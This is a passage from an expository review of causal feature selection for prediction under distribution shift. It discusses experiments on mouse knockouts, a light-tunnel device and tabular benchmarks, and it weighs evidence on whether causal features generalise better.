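Magliacane and colleagues used blood measurements from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, which studies mice with single genes switched off. Because researchers switched off the genes in living animals, no one had to assume equations for the data. The data covered 441 ordinary mice and about ten mice for each of 13 switched-off genes. From 16 blood traits, Magliacane and colleagues built 1,000 small prediction tasks, each with three traits and two of the genes. Each task was to predict one trait, the label, for mice with one of the two genes switched off.

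Their method abstained in 170 of the 1,000 tasks. In the other 830, it performed about as well as the baseline that ignores shifts.

This result is weak evidence against the method, because ten mice are too few to reveal most shifts. When we compare the average of one trait between 441 mice and ten mice at the 5% level, the difference must be at least 0.9 standard deviations for us to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a shift by testing for independence given other traits is usually even harder. Some knockouts may also have little effect on the chosen traits, which leaves little shift to guard against.

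It is also unclear whether the method's assumptions hold here, because these tasks include no measurements of gene activity. A gene could easily affect the label trait without acting through the other two traits, and the graph would then have an arrow from E to the label.

Pfister and colleagues studied liver samples from mice of 57 inbred strains fed either a low-fat or a high-fat diet. They took the activity of one gene from a known biological pathway as the label, used stabilized regression to find genes that predict it, and checked how many of those genes belonged to the same pathway. Across seven pathways, stabilized regression usually found at least as many pathway genes as competing methods did. Its advantage was less clear for protein measurements, where picking the most correlated genes often worked very well.

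This tests whether the method finds relevant genes. The researchers did not train on one diet and predict on the other, so the results don't show how well stable subsets predict after a shift.

### The light tunnel

The light tunnel is a computer-controlled tabletop device in which coloured light passes through two polarizing filters to a row of sensors. Researchers can change one part at a time, so they can take real measurements under shifts they choose. They also know much of the causal graph from physics.

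Goddard and Xiang used it to test a shift in the label's mechanism. The label was the brightness of the green light, divided into three levels. They had 1,000 measurements from each of three domains, one with mostly low brightness, one with mostly medium and one with mostly high. The effects of the light on the sensors stayed the same, as their method requires. They trained on two domains and tested on the third, repeating this 1,000 times for each choice of test domain with random subsamples of 750 measurements.

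The neural network version of their method was the most accurate in all three target domains. Ordinary logistic regression and neural networks were right at most about 50% of the time when the target was the low or high domain and about 25% when it was the medium domain. Random guessing among three levels would be right 33% of the time. Stabilized regression again did poorly, for the same reason as in the simulations.

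Kühne and colleagues used the tunnel for their prediction game. The label was whether the first infrared sensor read above a fixed level. The features were the three colour settings of the lamp and the infrared and visible-light readings at a second and a third position. The follower could change only the readings at the third position, by turning on an extra infrared lamp and rotating a filter.

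In the training data, these changes either were absent or happened only when the label was 1, so the third infrared reading predicted the label very well. But the follower could reverse this pattern. It chose from up to 49 settings to make the average prediction as low as possible.

The tunnel's builders provide a partial causal graph. If that graph were complete, the stable blanket would contain only the lamp's colours, and sensors at different positions would be independent given those colours. Tests on the training data rejected this independence in most cases. Kühne and colleagues suspect that a hidden common cause, such as background lighting, affects all the sensors. Adding this cause to the graph brings the two readings from the second position into the stable blanket, because they would carry information about it even though they are neither causes nor effects of the label.

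They compared the following predictors:

| Predictor | How they chose the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colours only | Incomplete graph | Stable, but less accurate than with the second position |
| Colours and second position | Graph with the hidden cause | Tied for the lowest error once the follower had at least five settings |
| Stabilized classification | Search of all 128 subsets, without a graph | Chose the colours and second position |
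| All features | No selection | Highest error when the follower had many settings |

The follower could noticeably change the average prediction only when the predictor used all the features. The follower could not change the label, so this fits the theorem that the average prediction from a stable subset equals the average label.

In this case, leaving out the hidden cause reduced accuracy but did not make the chosen features unstable, because the colours are a stable subset in both graphs.

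### Agreement with the theorems, and the effect of small samples

The experiments agree with the theorems on the main points. Unstable features help prediction when shifts are small but hurt it more and more as shifts grow. The stable blanket predicts better than the label's parents when it contains an unshifted child, and a search for stable subsets fails when the label's mechanism changes. The sepsis study also confirms that an interventional predictor need not have the lowest worst-case error.

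The theorems mostly concern predictors fitted to unlimited data. Small samples weaken the results, partly because independence tests make more mistakes, so a method is more likely to choose the wrong subset of features. When Magliacane and colleagues reduced their simulated samples from 1,000 to 100 per setting, their method's accuracy fell substantially. The baseline's accuracy also fell, but by less, because their method depends on the tests.

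The fitted predictor may also be inaccurate even when the subset is right. Kühne and colleagues repeated their nonlinear simulation with 1,000, 4,000 and 50,000 training samples. With more data, the errors of the predictors that used the parents or the stable blanket depended less on what the follower did. The predictor that used all the features remained unstable because it relied on the shifted child.

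Methods that aim for the same predictor can differ in accuracy when data are limited. Pfister and colleagues compared stabilized regression with instrumental-variable regression, which looks for coefficients that leave the prediction errors unrelated to the domain. In their simulations, both methods should find the same predictor given enough data and strong enough shifts. But stabilized regression had lower errors, especially in the second simulation, which had 1,000 features and only 500 training samples. They attribute this to averaging over several subsets of features.

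Kostin and colleagues report that real-world causal benchmarks support their theory of how many labelled target cases it takes to choose between candidate subsets.

The light tunnel experiment had much more data than the mouse experiment. Kühne and colleagues could collect 10,000 measurements in each of three training domains, and stabilized classification picked the expected subset out of 128. Magliacane and colleagues had about ten mice per knockout, and their method did no better than a method that ignored the shift.

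## Tests on shifts between real populations

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew what had changed. When the source and target are two real populations, usually nobody knows, but we can still compare how well different sets of features predict in the target. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran the main test of this kind on 16 tasks and found no benefit from restricting a predictor to causes of the label. The predictors that used all the features did best in every task.

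### The tasks and the feature sets

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a collection of datasets in table form whose domains differ naturally. Each task has a yes-or-no label, and its domains are groups of people or institutions. These are seven of them:

| Label | What separates the domains | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
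|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Region of the US | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Level of education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Voted in the national election | Region of the US | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Correct answer in an online learning tool | School | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |

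Nobody knows the true graphs, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, official sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. The arguably causal set adds features that plausibly affect the label, and features that do affect the label but may also be affected by it. In five tasks they also found anti-causal features, which are almost certainly effects of the label.

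For diabetes, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Nastl and Hardt put obesity in the arguably causal set because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. That set also includes income, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking and mental health. The anti-causal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke. They also include health insurance, because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to buy it.

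For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained tree-based models such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to withstand shifts. They tried 50 settings of each method and kept the setting most accurate on held-out source data, so no target data influenced the choice. The main comparison used 42,000 trained models, and further checks used 460,000.

### All the features together predicted best

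In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the source and the target, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal set came next, and those that used the causal set came last.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used the same feature sets on a selection of these tasks. Their average accuracies, in percent, show the size of the differences:

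| Method | Features | Source | Target | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Causal | 81.24 | 69.92 | 11.32 |
| XGBoost | Arguably causal | 84.84 | 76.72 | 8.12 |
| XGBoost | All | 85.22 | 77.00 | 8.22 |
| Simple neural network | Causal | 80.51 | 69.70 | 10.81 |
| Simple neural network | Arguably causal | 81.93 | 73.84 | 8.09 |
| Simple neural network | All | 83.64 | 73.29 | 10.35 |

The simple neural network did slightly better in the target with the arguably causal features than with all the features, as did two of the three methods designed for distribution shift that Reddy and colleagues tried. However, these results are averages over randomly chosen settings rather than scores from tuned models, and XGBoost with all the features still beat every other combination of model and features.

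Nastl and Hardt found that the lower accuracy of causal features did not generally come with a smaller drop in accuracy between source and target. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only for predicting deaths in hospital, where the model using them predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The accuracy of such a model changes only with how common that outcome is, so a small drop doesn't mean it has learned a stable relationship. In seven tasks, the causal features supported little more than this kind of prediction.

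Five methods that look for invariance automatically all failed to beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. One of them, invariant risk minimization, transforms the features so that the same classifier is best in every source domain. The comparison covers the eight tasks that had enough source domains to try these methods.

Procedures for finding the label's parents usually returned none. Invariant causal prediction returned parents in one of six tasks, the PC algorithm in four of 14, and the related FCI algorithm in one of 14. For diabetes, both PC and FCI returned high blood pressure as the only parent, though Nastl and Hardt regard it as an effect of diabetes. The two algorithms may have been at a disadvantage because their independence test required the researchers to divide every continuous variable into five bins.

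Nastl and Hardt also checked whether errors in sorting the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, and tried 500 random feature subsets in each of 14 tasks. Some of these subsets significantly beat the full set in the online learning task, but none did in any other task. The random subsets that beat it all left out the skill that a question tests, such as rounding.

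That is odd, because the skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly. Nastl and Hardt don't explain it, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between schools. The model may have seen too few examples of some skills in the training schools. Alternatively, teachers may give harder skills to stronger students. Skill would then be a collider between the school and the student's ability, so including it would open a path from the school to the label.

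The random subsets are a weaker check than you might expect from their number. The income task alone has about 8 million possible subsets, and a random subset that leaves out a harmful feature usually leaves out useful ones too.

### Why the causal features were not stable subsets

These results contradict the common advice to use only the known causes of a label when the population may change. Following that advice would have made predictions worse on these data. The results provide much less evidence about stable subsets, because the causal set was often unstable and missing some of the label's parents.

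For example, if obesity causes diabetes and is more common in some racial groups than in others, there is a path E → obesity → diabetes. The causal set leaves obesity out, so the path stays open and the set fails the separation test. The arguably causal set blocks this path, but it may contain shifted children of the label, such as mental distress caused by the disease. Nastl and Hardt describe both sets as approximations of the true parents.

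In some tasks, no subset of the features could have passed. When the label is high blood pressure, the domains are categories of body mass index, and the target domain is people who are overweight or obese. Nastl and Hardt list obesity as an arguable cause of high blood pressure, but body mass index is not among the features. Unless obesity affects blood pressure only through included features such as diabetes, the domain variable E has an arrow into the label. The same problem arises when the label is public health insurance and the domains are people with and without a disability, because a disability can itself qualify someone for coverage.

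The training data can also lack feature values that occur in the target population. In the voting task, the causal features include the state where a person lives, and the target population is the South. No southern state appears in the training data, so the model cannot learn how living in one affects turnout.

Nastl and Hardt argue that data like these are unlikely to meet the theorems' assumptions, though they do not dispute the theorems themselves. They also doubt that causal relationships are as universal as machine learning researchers suppose. Their example is that smaller classes seem to have improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. In the terms used here, the label's own mechanism differs between the two states. Food stamps may be another case, since Reddy and colleagues point out that eligibility rules vary by state.

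Nobody in this study tried to construct a stable blanket, which would have required specifying which mechanisms differ between, for example, New England and the rest of the country.

### Why effects of the label helped

In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal or arguably causal set improved accuracy in the target. Nastl and Hardt found this astounding, because the anti-causal features alone did no better than a constant prediction in the source and, in two tasks, did extremely badly in the target.

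The separation test can explain this pattern, because a feature that is unstable by itself can still belong in the stable blanket. In the polluted district, for example, the symptom score is unstable by itself but stable together with exposure, and the two predict better than exposure alone.

The theory predicts this result if the label's children have not shifted. The result is not strong evidence that they haven't, because a child that has shifted only a little also improves predictions.

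### Were the shifts too small to matter?

In the clinic, leaving out the shifted lab reading helped only when the shift was large enough. Nastl and Hardt found something similar in simulations with features that caused the label, were caused by it, or shared a cause with it. They shifted one kind of variable at a time, by increasing amounts. Using all the features gave the best accuracy in the target except when only the effects of the label shifted and the shift was strong. In that case, the causal features did best.

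One of their checks on the real data suggests that large shifts of this kind were rare. For most tasks, they started with the arguably causal features and added each remaining feature in turn. Accuracy in the target stayed about the same or improved. Adding a child of the label whose mechanism had changed greatly should have noticeably lowered accuracy. The check could miss such a child if it was already in the arguably causal set.

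Measuring accuracy may also hide some damage. A prediction counts as correct if the label the model considers more probable is right. If a shift makes a model predict a 20% risk when the true risk is 40%, its accuracy doesn't change, but a doctor who relied on the number would be misled. Nastl and Hardt found the same results with balanced accuracy, which gives both label values equal weight, but that measure also ignores how far off a probability is.

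Their own explanation is that if every domain is a reweighted version of every other, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain has the fewest in all of them, so we should use every feature to approximate it as well as we can. This is correct if the weights depend only on the features. The shift is then covariate shift, and the full feature set is a stable subset.

It can fail if the weights also depend on the label. In the earlier label shift example, if the share of people who are ill rises from 10% to 50%, the chance that someone with the symptom is ill rises from 47% to 89%, so the best guess changes from healthy to ill.

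### The hidden confounding explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of the full feature set to hidden common causes whose distribution differs between domains. When such causes exist, a predictor that uses only the label's causal parents can fail. According to Reddy and colleagues, features with no causal connection to the label can then help because they carry information about the hidden cause.

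An example shows how this works. Let H be poverty, which nobody recorded, and suppose its average is m in the target and 0 in the source. The clinic records exposure X1 and a neighbourhood income score P, which has no effect on the disease:

- H = m + noise
- X1 = H + noise
- P = H + noise
- Y = X1 + H + noise

Each noise term is independent with variance 1. No subset is stable, since E affects H and H affects the label directly. To predict severity, a model must estimate H. A model trained at the source with exposure alone estimates it as X1/2, which is too low by m/2 on average in the target. With both features the estimate is (X1 + P)/3, which is too low by only m/3. If there are k such scores, each with its own noise, the squared error in the target is

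1 + 1/(k + 2) + m²/(k + 2)²

| Features | m = 0 (source) | m = 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| X1 and one score | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| X1 and three scores | 1.20 | 1.36 | 0.16 |

Each score reduces the error in both domains and also the increase in error from one to the other, which is the pattern Nastl and Hardt found. This pattern depends on the scores having the same relationship to poverty everywhere. If a score's mechanism also shifts, adding that score can make predictions worse.

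Some of Nastl and Hardt's results fit this explanation. When they removed features they considered neither causes nor effects, accuracy in the target sometimes fell significantly. For income, these features included marital status and insurance through an employer, which both reflect a person's wider economic situation.

The evidence that hidden confounding is the main reason is weaker. Reddy and colleagues found that the label, the features and the relationship between them all differ across domains in eight datasets, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But the same differences would appear without any hidden variable if E had separate arrows into the features and the label.

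Some of the estimates are also impossible. Dependence is measured by mutual information, which cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. But the estimated dependence between label and domain given the features is between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of the eight datasets.

Their theory also goes further than the example: under hidden confounding, a predictor should make the most of the information that features carry about the label within each domain. But the proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only if the features are exactly as informative within domains as in the pooled data, and often they aren't. The pneumonia detector, for instance, ranked images from the two pooled hospitals much better than images from either hospital alone.

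### Later studies that report gains

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, trained a network on intensive care patients aged 75 or under and tested it on 51,617 patients aged 76 or over. The network predicts six outcomes, including sepsis, acute kidney injury and death, from up to 39 variables. For each outcome, the method selects 17 to 27 variables as direct causes.

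The version restricted to these variables matched or beat four other methods in most comparisons. Three were designed for shifts, including invariant risk minimization, and the fourth was dropout, a standard way to limit overfitting. But Cheng and colleagues' network did even better when they gave it all 39 variables. This comparison bears most directly on feature selection, and its result matches Nastl and Hardt's. Splitting the patients by date of admission instead of age led to similar conclusions.

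It is also doubtful that the selected variables are causes. The method keeps variables that help the network predict a later outcome, and penalizes the number kept. One variable selected for kidney injury is creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors measure to diagnose the condition. High creatinine is a sign that the kidneys are already failing, so it could predict the diagnosis well without causing the injury.

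Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, report larger gains on US census data. Their system learns a causal graph, groups the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others, and uses the groups to guide a search for useful combinations of features. They compared it with the original features and with GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance. The table gives F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect:

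| Task and shift | Features | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | Original | 0.811 | 0.688 |
| | GRFG | 0.812 | 0.633 |
| | CAFE | 0.799 | 0.737 |
| Employment, California to Texas | Original | 0.809 | 0.666 |
| | GRFG | 0.750 | 0.392 |
| | CAFE | 0.804 | 0.765 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | Original | 0.688 | 0.597 |
| | GRFG | 0.757 | 0.371 |
| | CAFE | 0.789 | 0.721 |

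GRFG is a weak baseline here because it did worse in the target than the original features in all three cases. CAFE beat the original features in the target by 0.05 to 0.12. In the comparison over time, most of that gain also appeared in the source, so it reflects better features in general more than resistance to the shift. These tests used XGBoost with default settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned their classifiers, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

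CAFE also doesn't test whether dropping unstable features helps, because every group remains available to the search. Malarkkan and colleagues did compare the causal groups with random groups of the same size, and the causal groups gave scores 5–12% higher. But they don't report this comparison for the census shifts, so we can't tell how much of the robustness there comes from the causal graph.

Their simulations do support two of the explanations for Nastl and Hardt's results. CAFE's advantage over GRFG shrank from 4.3% to 1.2% when the researchers hid three of the label's parents instead of one, and it disappeared when they made a large change to the label's mechanism.

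Other recent gains come from image benchmarks. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, report state-of-the-art accuracy on three of them with a method that chooses among three kinds of invariance: the label is independent of the domain given the learned features, as for a stable subset; the features are independent of the domain given the label; or the features are independent of the domain unconditionally. They argue that enforcing the wrong kind discards predictive information, which might help explain why methods committed to a single kind did poorly on Nastl and Hardt's tasks. But their method builds new features from pixels, so its success is weak evidence about how to choose among features already measured.

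### What would count as a fair test

Nastl and Hardt argue that the burden of proof now lies with proponents of causal methods, who should supply real datasets on which these methods outperform the alternatives. One of the two places they suggest looking is the case of the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.

The other is a model that predicted deaths in hospital from records made in 2001 and 2002. In 2008 the hospital changed its computer system, and predictions from the raw records became much worse. The predictions held up well when researchers first merged different records of the same bodily measurement. Nastl and Hardt say this could support causal modelling if the merged measurements reflect causal relationships. However, merging may have helped simply because it undid a change in how the hospital stored its data, which takes no knowledge of what causes death.

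A dataset chosen because a shift did serious harm would show that causal selection can help, but not how often it does. Nastl and Hardt's tasks are closer to an ordinary sample of available data, but each has only a few domains, so they can't rule out the rare, severe shifts that worst-case guarantees are meant to cover.

When the graph is unknown, a difference in target accuracy also has several possible causes. A supposedly causal set of features may do badly because it is unstable, or because it is stable but uninformative. It may do well because it leaves out noisy features that would hurt a predictor trained on a small sample even without a shift.

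Labelled target data can distinguish some of these possibilities without a graph. Suppose we train one model on the causal features in the source and another on the same features in the target. If both predict equally well in the target, the relationship between those features and the outcome carried over, and any remaining disadvantage compared with a target-trained model that uses all the features comes from the omitted features. If the second model is clearly better, and both had enough data covering the same range of values, the relationship changed. Nastl and Hardt trained only on source data, so their results don't separate the error due to omitted features from the error due to a changed relationship, but most of their datasets contain the target labels needed to do so.

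Even this comparison would not identify the cause of a change. A hidden common cause, a new mechanism for the label and a shifted child mistaken for a parent can all produce the same difference between the two models. And a relationship that stays the same across these two populations may still not hold in a third.
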